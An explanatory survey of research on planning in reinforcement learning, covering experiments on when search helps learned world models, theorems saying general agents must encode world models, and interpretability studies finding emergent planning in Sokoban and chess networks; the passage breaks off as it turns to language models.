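A system that controls a robot or plays an unfamiliar video game rarely knows the rules of its world perfectly, as a chess program does. To plan, it usually has to use a world model learned from experience.

A learned model has three common uses. It can shape the network's *representation*, the list of numbers the network converts each observation into, because the network must keep the information it needs to predict what happens next. It can simulate experience for the policy to learn from. It can also support search before each action.

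On the standard benchmarks, most of the advantage of a learned model comes from better representations and training. Searching when choosing an action often changes the score by only a few per cent, and sometimes lowers it. The largest recent gain is on simulated humanoid robots with hands, where an agent that searches scored nearly twice as high as its predecessor, which did not.

### Replaying experience instead of simulating it

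Many model-free systems use experience replay, which means they store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) points out that this stored experience works like a perfectly accurate model that covers only situations the system has already met. A learned model that simulates one step from those same situations can at best reproduce what is already stored. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected replay to do at least as well as a model used only to generate practice in this way.

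Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari video games by comparing SimPLe, a model-based system, with Rainbow, a model-free system with replay. SimPLe had learned each game from about 100,000 interactions, or two hours of play, and trained its policy entirely on simulated experience, using about 15 million steps. Rainbow's original settings suited 50 million interactions. They adjusted it for small amounts of data, mainly by training it after every interaction instead of every fourth, and by counting 20 steps of real reward instead of three before relying on a value estimate.

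The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and exceeded it by about 25 per cent after 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It needed only about 3 million replayed steps, which take less computation than simulated ones. Rainbow did worse with its original settings, so a model-free system can look wasteful because nobody has tuned it for scarce data.

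Replay can't help a system decide what to do in a situation it has never seen, but van Hasselt and colleagues expected a model to be useful there. In a small maze with four rooms, an agent that searched further ahead with its learned model finished in fewer steps. Model errors also do less harm when the model only guides behaviour than when the agent trains on its predictions. An agent that tries a predicted shortcut that doesn't exist will fail and correct the model, whereas practising on the same prediction trains its policy on something that never happens.

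### Which of MuZero's searches matter

MuZero, the game-playing program that learns its own model, uses search both to choose its actions and to train its network, which learns to reproduce the search results. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these two uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, nine-by-nine Go and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full program.

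| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Only to produce training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes, and also when tested | 100 |

The version in the top row still looked one step ahead to produce its training targets, so it wasn't completely free of a model.

A network that trained with search and then acted without it kept about 90 per cent of the full program's performance. Search improved training both by giving the network better answers to copy and by leading it into more informative situations. Training often didn't need deep search, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

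Search during testing made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the system must swing up a two-part pendulum. The Go result is consistent with the large gains from search in chess and Hex. In most of the other tasks, a developer could remove search after training and lose little performance.

Errors in the model don't fully explain why search added so little. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, the median gain was only about two percentage points. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator, when they used breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn instead of concentrating on those the policy prefers. The value function had mostly learned about actions the policy tended to take, and its estimates for other actions were probably much less reliable. With breadth-first search, the agent acted on some of those bad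 estimates.

Planning also gave limited help in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers trained agents on a few mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the real simulator improved their scores somewhat, but training directly on the new mazes would have worked far better. Search can get a robot around a crate if the rest of the robot's knowledge still applies, but the Pac-Man agents relied on value estimates that carried over poorly to the new mazes.

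### A model that only shapes the network

Two later model-based systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, each learned many different tasks without new settings for each task. DreamerV3 plans only during training, while TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead before every action. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that both systems owed much of their success to the representations their networks had to develop to make predictions.

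To test this, they built MR.Q, which learns to predict but never simulates or searches. Its network converts each state and action into 512 numbers, and is trained so that a linear formula can use them to predict the reward, the representation of the next state, and whether the episode will end. This training uses short sequences of recorded steps. A separate policy and value function then learn from the 512 numbers by ordinary model-free methods. When MR.Q acts, it runs its policy once and does not use the predictor.

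As with the combination lock, prediction gives the network something to learn from even when every reward is 0. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that when values are a weighted sum of fixed features, a standard model-free rule and a model fitted to the same features produce the same values. In that simple case, simulating the future adds nothing once the features are set, so it makes sense to focus on finding good features.

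They tested MR.Q with a single group of settings on 118 environments: 57 Atari games, five locomotion tasks from the Gym collection, and 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each in two versions, one with camera images and one with direct measurements of the robot's body. MR.Q had the highest average score in both versions of the Control Suite. On Gym it was slightly behind TD7, a model-free method that does especially well there. DreamerV3 did better on Atari, but it has 40 times as many parameters and failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks. MR.Q also trained and ran substantially faster than the general-purpose model-based systems.

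Scores fell when Fujimoto and colleagues removed prediction and trained the whole network on values alone. The drop was 0.78 on Atari, where 1 is human performance, and 0.56 on Gym, where 1 is the score of TD3, an older model-free method. In the Control Suite, where the maximum is 1, the drop was 0.19 when the agent received measurements and 0.07 when it received images.

MR.Q learns to predict the consequences of its actions, but researchers call it model-free because it never uses those predictions to plan. A ban on search would therefore permit MR.Q, while a ban on learned world models would not. Its success is good evidence that a system doesn't need search on these tasks. Its scores drop when prediction is removed, which suggests that a strict ban on learning how the world responds would hurt performance more than a ban on search.

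### Why adding search can lower the score

MR.Q already has a predictor, so adding search to it should be easy. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using the search procedure from TD-MPC2. Before each action, the procedure generates 512 sequences of three actions, a few proposed by the policy and the rest random. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final state. It then generates new sequences near the 64 best and repeats the process for six rounds. The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence before searching again.

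The two systems have similar networks and training objectives, so Chang and colleagues could add search to MR.Q, remove it from TD-MPC2, and compare the effects. Search made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17 tasks. It improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 Control Suite tasks but only one of five Gym tasks. Model accuracy didn't explain the difference. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the two models predicted the next state about equally well, and MR.Q's error in predicting total reward was about a tenth of TD-MPC2's. Search still lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

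Even a perfect model doesn't guarantee that search will succeed. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine send it to a dead end for good. The only reward is at the end of the chain. Suppose the agent simulates m random sequences of n actions. The chance that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)ᵐ.

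With 1,000 sequences of three actions, this probability is about 0.63. With 1,000 sequences of ten actions, it is about one in ten million, even though the model and value function contain no errors.

This example shows a weakness of blind sampling, not of every kind of search. An agent that checked each action's value one step ahead would always choose correctly, and a search that abandoned dead ends would need only 100 predictions to plan ten steps. But a robot can't list all its possible actions when each one combines motor commands that can take any value. It has to sample, which is one reason systems like TD-MPC2 plan only three steps ahead and rely on a value function beyond that.

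The damage to MR.Q seems to come mainly from this value function. It learns from the formula

value of an action = reward + γ × (value of the policy's next action).

Without search, the robot carries out the actions that the policy chooses, so experience soon corrects any bad estimates. When search chooses the actions instead, the formula still uses the value of what the policy would have done, but the robot rarely tries those actions, and an estimate that is too high can go uncorrected. The policy learns to favour actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick the overestimated ones, and the formula then spreads these errors to earlier states. Researchers call the result *overestimation bias*.

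Searching for the highest score makes matters worse, because comparing more actions makes the search more likely to choose one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 50 points, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65. With 512 actions, it will average about 80.

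Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the rewards the agents later earned. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every task. Overestimation was smallest in the only task that improved, controlling a four-legged "ant". TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its estimates were still far too high on the five tasks where search made it perform worse. Using search in the training formula as well would remove the mismatch, but a single training update would then require 256 searches.

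### Search with pessimistic values

MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their ten estimates, both in training and when it scores imagined futures. The estimates tend to be close together for familiar actions, so taking the lowest changes little, but they vary more for unfamiliar actions, where the lowest is likely to be well below the average. This makes the system less likely to choose an action merely because one estimate is too high.

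The table compares average scores after a million steps. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, which is harder to control when it has hands. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are rewards divided by 1,000.

| Benchmark | MR.Q (no search) | MR.Q with search added | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
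| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The corrected agent performs about 5 per cent better than MR.Q on Gym and about 4 per cent worse on the Control Suite. It performs 23 per cent better on the humanoid without hands and 87 per cent better on the humanoid with hands. It also beats SimbaV2, another strong model-free method, everywhere except on the Control Suite. Search may help most with complicated bodies because a policy network has more trouble finding the best combination of many motor commands in one attempt, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

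These figures probably don't measure the effect of search alone, because MRS.Q also has more value functions than MR.Q and a few different settings. The extra value functions are essential, since with only two value functions, MRS.Q's score on the humanoid with hands fell by 0.40, which would put it below MR.Q. Using the minimum of ten value estimates also improved TD-MPC2 on all four benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.11.

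Search also made training much slower. On a running task, MR.Q took 10 hours to train, TD-MPC2 took 45 and MRS.Q took 53. Giving MR.Q ten value functions raised its time only to 16 hours, so most of MRS.Q's extra time went into searching. That extra time is easier to justify on a physical robot than in a fast simulator, where more trials can be run quickly.

### When search saves real trials

*Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence for search, because it adds search to existing model-free methods without changing their training rules. In the resulting system, QWM, the policy and value function learn only from real experience. Before each action, the policy generates several candidates, and a world model predicts where each would lead. The policy then generates follow-up actions from the predicted states. QWM scores each candidate by combining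 the direct value estimate for that action with estimates from further along the predicted path.

The tasks required a simulated robot arm to move objects, for example by fitting a square nut onto a peg or hanging up a tool. QWM learned from fewer real trials than EXPO and RLPD, the model-free methods Dong and colleagues built it on. Its advantage over EXPO was larger on the harder tasks. TD-MPC2 succeeded only at lifting an object in the same number of training steps.

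Part of the gain came from collecting better experience. Searching during both data collection and testing worked more consistently than searching during only one. On tasks with camera images, search was practical for Dong and colleagues only during data collection, but it still improved learning overall. A developer who bans search only in the finished product could still use it to collect data.

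QWM worked best with a shallow search that gave values one step into the imagined future a weight of only 0.2. Looking two steps ahead generally worked better than looking one step ahead, but comparing too many candidates could lower performance. These results are consistent with the idea that a wider or deeper search creates more opportunities to exploit errors.

A system can also use its time before acting to retrain its policy for the current situation. Before every action, *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) makes temporary copies of the policy and value function and trains both on simulated experience. The retrained policy outperformed the stored one across the locomotion tasks. AMBI beat TD-MPC2 at making a humanoid walk and run but did worse overall on a set of manipulation tasks. Retraining only the policy, with the value function fixed, brought little improvement, so the benefit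 of the extra computation again seems to come from better value estimates.

### Choosing among imagined futures

Some recent robot models generate an action together with images of its expected result. One natural way to plan with them is to generate several such pairs and carry out the action whose predicted result looks best. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could achieve with Cosmos Policy, one such model, in simulated kitchens. At each of 48 decisions, they generated 16 candidate actions, tried each from the same simulator state, and recorded whether the robot eventually succeeded.

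Choosing at random among the 16 candidates led to success 68.9 per cent of the time. Perfect choices would have raised this to 79.2 per cent, a gain of only about 10 percentage points from one decision. At 42 of the 48 decisions, the choice made no difference because all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed. Yuan and colleagues tested three selection methods on these candidates, including the model's own value estimate and the judgement of a model that handles images and text, and none did better than chance.

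In full runs on 24 tasks, the best method, which chose among four candidates at every decision, succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time. A robot that generated only one candidate succeeded 65.9 per cent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. World Action Planner gained far more from previewing its movements, perhaps because it could revise a bad proposal and because its tests went beyond single familiar tasks. Generating alternatives helps little if they all lead to the same outcome or if the system can't identify the good ones.

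A learned planner can also do better than search with the same world model. In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) built HIJP, which receives an image of the goal and directly predicts the next action towards it. A world model predicts the result of that action, and HIJP predicts another action from there. After five rounds it has a plan, without having generated or compared alternatives. It is trained on recordings, where any later observation can serve as the goal for an earlier one.

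Across four tasks, HIJP succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the best search-based rival. It also planned between 1.9 and 16.5 times as fast as one of those rivals. When Du and colleagues replaced HIJP's planner with a search but kept its representation and world model, average success on three of the tasks fell from 82.5 to 69.3 per cent. This comparison may put search at a disadvantage, because HIJP's representation developed alongside its original planner. A better search procedure might also recover some of the loss.

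A small experiment illustrates how extra search can go wrong. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied how many rounds a system spent improving its plan at one point in a block-pushing task. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds, the system succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. All the changes came from a single scene, so the trend could easily be chance. In that scene, the longer search found plans that the world model rated as closer to the goal, but the robot failed when it carried them out.

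A developer could still build HIJP or MR.Q under a ban on search (comparing possible futures), but not under a ban on learned world models. HIJP depends on a learned world model every time it plans.

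## Must a capable general agent contain a model of its world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that no training method can produce an agent with one broad kind of generality unless the agent also learns a world model. If an agent can achieve enough different goals with many stages, we can work out from its choices how the world responds to its actions. A developer who wants this kind of generality therefore can't avoid the effort of learning a world model, which Brooks hoped robots could do without by using the world as its own model.

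Long before this proof, in 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which many people took to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that a controller that always takes the same action could count as a model under that theorem. Their own standard is stricter because it requires the policy to determine the probability of every outcome of every action, to within a stated error.

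### What the theorem counts as a general agent

The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. The rules must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The key-and-door puzzle fails this last condition because the robot can't lock the door again. The world model is the full list of transition probabilities, which are the probabilities for the next state.

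Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and the agent must achieve each sub-goal now, at the next step or eventually. "Eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step" has two sub-goals, so its *depth* is 2. Reaching the kitchen might take hundreds of steps, but it adds only 1 to the depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

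For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent learned or what is inside it, so it includes networks that learned without a model.

### Reading probabilities from choices

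Theorem 1 states that if n is greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds as often as possible (δ = 0) at a depth of n = 51, the error is at most 0.1, about the typical error of an estimate based on 25 trials of the action. At a depth of 5,001, the limit falls to 0.01. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible (δ = 0.9) must encode the probability to within 0.1 if it achieves that success rate at a depth of 501.

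The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0, the estimate for an outcome with a 1 per cent probability can be off by 2 percentage points, so an agent could meet the standard without representing the outcome as possible.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot can pull a stiff lever that opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time, and that the hatch then shuts again. The robot can press a red button and then try to have the hatch open at most k times in 25 pulls, or press a blue button and try to have it open more than k times. It has no deadline and can always get back to the lever, so its chances depend only on k and on how often the lever works.

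When k is 17, the blue goal succeeds 51 per cent of the time and the red goal 49 per cent. When k is 18, red succeeds 66 per cent of the time and blue 34 per cent. A perfect agent therefore presses blue for every k up to 17 and red from 18 onwards. Dividing the halfway point, 17.5, by the 25 pulls gives an estimate of 0.70. An agent with δ = 0.2 could also press red when k is 17, because red is only slightly less likely to succeed. It couldn't do so when k is 16, because red is then less than half as likely to succeed as blue. Its choices would give an estimate of either 0.66 or 0.70.

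Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete model. The procedure uses only the robot's first choice of button, and the robot never has to pull the lever, so the information must already be in the policy and can't come from watching the world.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each goal offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as the hatch opening 25 times in a row or staying shut eight times in a row. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps.

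At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced.

These errors are about as small as the agents' data allow. In 10,000 random steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action comes up about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have extracted nearly all the information the agents had learned about their environment.

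But each agent had estimated a world model from its data and used it to plan. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from an agent with very uneven abilities, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Agents that only look one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero, so it gives no limit on the error. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for each transition probability.

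Suppose the robot has two levers, wants the hatch open at the next step, and pulls the left one. An observer learns that the left lever is at least as likely to open the hatch as the right one. But the probabilities might be 70 and 20 per cent, 7 and 2 per cent, or equal. Goals with many pulls reveal more because they compare how often a lever opens the hatch with a fixed number, k, instead of with another lever.

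A system with a short enough horizon could therefore do its job perfectly without a full world model, which matters for proposals to train myopic AI. It would avoid the work of learning such a model, but it might be unable to achieve goals with several stages.

The theorem is compatible with myopic systems knowing a lot about the world. In a world with 20 states, there are about a million possible sets of acceptable next states, and the agent must know the best action for each. The easiest way for a network to learn this might be to predict what each action does. Neither theorem covers an agent that pursues single distant goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen", because these goals have a depth of 1 but may take many steps.

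An agent that looks only one step ahead can still need a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considered agents that choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds. If an agent always chooses correctly among ten lotteries with evenly spaced odds, its choices reveal the event's probability with a typical error of at most 0.05, even if the event is only one step away. The known odds provide the fixed comparison that the two levers lacked. A myopic system that accurately forecasts the effects of actions must therefore encode the probabilities of those effects.

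### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its guarantees are weaker.

An agent that chooses its button by flipping a coin reveals nothing about the lever. It still succeeds half the time whatever k is, which is always at least half the best possible rate, so the extended theorem requires δ to be below 1/2. For a perfect agent, with 25 pulls and P = 0.5, the limit on the error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

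The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the lever 25 times, and no other strategy would do better, so only its first choice has to be well informed. Cifuentes notes that such an agent may achieve a goal without realising it, and that the result might fail if slow agents were penalised. The result does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can then be optimal without knowing how its world works.

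Nayebi studied goals of that second kind. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so an agent's success doesn't generally reveal the true transition probabilities. But a competent agent still needs to predict its observations, and it needs memory. Suppose two pasts lead to the same observation, and an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening after one and a 10 per cent chance after the other. If both pasts are equally common, an agent that can't remember which one occurred wins half its bets, while one that remembers can win 90 per cent.

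Nayebi's results also require the agent to do well only on average across the test goals, which is more realistic than requiring it for every goal. But part of the limit on the average error then no longer shrinks as the goals get deeper. If the agent's success rate is on average 10 per cent below the best possible, the limit stays above 0.1 however deep the goals are.

### Whether useful agents face such goals

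Random wandering would also be good enough in a fully visible world without deadlines, so the test goals mostly measure how well the agent bets and hardly measure how well it gets around. An agent that can always tell whether a lever is likely to work more than k times in 25 pulls unsurprisingly has information about that lever. The theorem's relevance depends on whether a useful agent has to make such judgements.

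The original goals are also complicated. Together, the red and blue goals cover all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences of results. Cifuentes proved that goals with only two alternatives are enough, using runs of successes and failures like those in the experiment. But if the lever works 70 per cent of the time, 25 successes in a row happen about once in 7,500 attempts, and eight failures in a row about once in 15,000. Training that rewards success would rarely reward either run, so a useful agent might never learn which run is more likely.

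More ordinary goals require much less knowledge. The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* considers an agent that maximises a single reward that depends only on the state. If every possible world is equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy provides S log₂ A bits of information about the world, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The world in the experiment has 20 states and five actions, so the policy provides about 46 bits, just enough to identify the best action in each state, whereas a full model of that world consists of 2,000 probabilities.

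Richens and colleagues partly answer the concern about unusual goals. Their proof needs only a small set of the possible goals, and they expect many other sets would work too. The average-case results also help, because they allow an agent to fail at some goals. Still, nobody has shown that the jobs people want general agents to do include a suitable set.

### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish that an agent uses the encoded model to plan. For example, a robot could have a table that lists which button to press for each lever and each value of k. The row where the entries change from blue to red reveals how well the lever works. A person could extract a world model from the table, although the robot only looks up rows and has no component that makes predictions.

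Such a table stores the information inefficiently. For the world in the experiment, it would need 26 entries for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 52,000 in all. Storing the 2,000 probabilities and calculating the answers from them would take less space. A network with limited capacity might therefore learn something closer to a real predictor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Even a network that makes predictions may not plan with them, as MR.Q shows.

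Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term has become ambiguous, and that people can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. The table contains one in that sense. If a world model has to be a working predictor, the theorem shows only that someone could build one from the agent's choices.

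A stronger theorem would show that capable systems are likely to contain both a world model and a search process. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes this as an unproved conjecture about a system's internal structure and offers $5,000 for a precise statement and proof. The results of Richens, Cifuentes and Nayebi don't settle the conjecture, because they concern what can be inferred from an agent's behaviour, and finding out whether a particular network plans requires looking inside it.

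### What happens to the saving

Under the theorem, a developer can still train a general agent by model-free methods, and those methods don't necessarily need more experience than model-based ones. But they can't save experience by not learning how the environment works. A robot that only fetches keys can ignore the television in the room. If people can also ask it to produce particular sequences of events on the television, it has to learn how the television responds.

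The knowledge required also implies a rough minimum amount of experience. To be competent at goals of depth 51, an agent must know each transition about as well as it would after 25 tries. In the 20-state world, trying each action 25 times in each state would take 2,500 trials. An agent could need fewer if it had demonstrations or could generalise from similar situations, but those would have to supply the missing information.

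Narrower agents can manage with a much less complete model of the world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the theorem for agents that are competent with only some actions in some states. Their policies must encode accurate predictions for those actions, but not for the rest. A robot arm that only moves uncovered blocks doesn't need to predict what would happen if it pulled a block from the bottom of a stack.

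Such partial models can even be better for planning than complete ones. A small experiment by Khetarpal and colleagues, with only four runs, illustrates this. They used a language model to predict the results of moving three blocks on a simulated table. When the search considered every action, it never found a rewarding state within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the actions that seemed possible, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one.

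Some kinds of generality require more than transition probabilities. Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), proved that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes to its world must have learned approximately what causes what. For example, if a lamp and a heater always come on together, an agent can predict both without knowing whether one switches on the other, but it would need to know that to predict what happens if someone removes the lamp.

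A designer who bans learned world models can either accept a narrower system or let the policy hold the same information in another form.

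## Do systems built without a planner learn to plan anyway?

A network with no built-in search procedure may still have learned to do something like a search as it computes its output. If such planning contributes to the performance of the searchless chess and control networks, a system that did not plan at all would fall further behind systems that search than these networks do.

To find out whether a network plans, researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute from each input.

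### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as where a box will go next. If it does much better than a similar probe that sees only the raw input, the network has probably computed that information. But the network may not use it, and the information may have nothing to do with planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model counting in twos: 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although counting in twos takes no planning.

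An *intervention* changes the activations while the network runs. Researchers can set some of them to zero, push them in a chosen direction, or replace them with activations from a different input. If the activations contain a plan that the network follows, changing the plan should change the behaviour in a predictable way.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it using model-free reinforcement learning and no search procedure. The network learned from relatively little data and solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. This looked like planning, but it could also have come from very good rules of thumb.

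In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board. It runs through the layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it can keep working on the same problem.

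For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 parameters (32 × 5), so it could hardly have solved the puzzles itself. It still did far better than a probe that received the board.

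The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. Bush and colleagues saw several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This is much like parallel *bidirectional search*, a planning method that works from both ends until the routes meet. The method can save a lot of work. If every position had four continuations and the solution took ten steps, a search from one end might examine about a million sequences (4¹⁰), while two searches of five steps would examine about 2,000.

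The network also revised routes that had problems. In some puzzles, it first formed a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it switched a box to a different target. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, the routes predicted the player's later moves steadily better.

To test whether the network followed these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long way to the same result. In 200 puzzles the choice concerned the player's path, and in another 200 it concerned a box's path. Each set had 25 designs in eight orientations. The network normally chose the short way. They then used the directions that the probes had learned to alter its activations, adding "never" to squares on the short path and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. The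 table shows the percentage of puzzles that the network then solved the long way, with random changes of similar size for comparison.

| Path and type of change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's path, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

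The random changes sometimes worked too, but their success varied widely between sets of directions. The probe directions were much more reliable, especially in the last layer.

Plans and planning-like behaviour also developed together. Over the first 50 million training steps, versions of the network with more readable plans tended to gain more from five steps of thinking time.

### How the network builds a route

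*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network had plans that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute, and training rewarded this habit.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the method from the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how one set of activations affects the next. The network stores 96 grids of activations, and 59 of them hold routes. In one grid, for instance, a high number on a square means a box there will move down.

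Some weights extend a route by one square in the direction of the push, so they encode where a push would take a box, which is part of a world model. The same weights can pass back negative numbers produced by walls and other obstacles along a route until it fades and another takes its place. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a puzzle with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections between the competing grids, both routes stayed active.

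Erasing what the 59 route grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 grids. The team found the same mechanisms in four more networks that they had trained separately. The original network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. Using what they had learned about its mechanisms, the team multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

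### Look-ahead in chess networks

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well because the network's activations have the same grid layout as the board. Leela's chess network is a harder test because it normally works with a search program, which could have made internal look-ahead unnecessary.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports signs of look-ahead in tactical positions with one clearly best line of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the three tests behind this finding. In the first, the researchers altered a position slightly so that the network's preferred move became less likely, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. The copying reduced the probability of the correct move by an unusually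 large amount at squares where later moves of the winning line would land, although the network outputs only the next move. In the second, they cut a single connection between the landing squares of the player's first and second moves, which also made the correct first move much less likely. In the third, probes could predict the player's second move from the activations.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looked ahead depended strongly on the position.

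Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's final output step to each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have played at that point. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move, but the network ended up choosing a different one. They repeated the three tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual.

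The winning line in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles included a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet 97 per cent of the time, its value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it played. The later layers seem to favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A network can therefore plan successfully and still follow a general preference instead, so poor performance is not good evidence that it doesn't plan.

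### Language models that prepare a later word

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, and their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next one. Rhyming verse shows whether they also prepare for later words.

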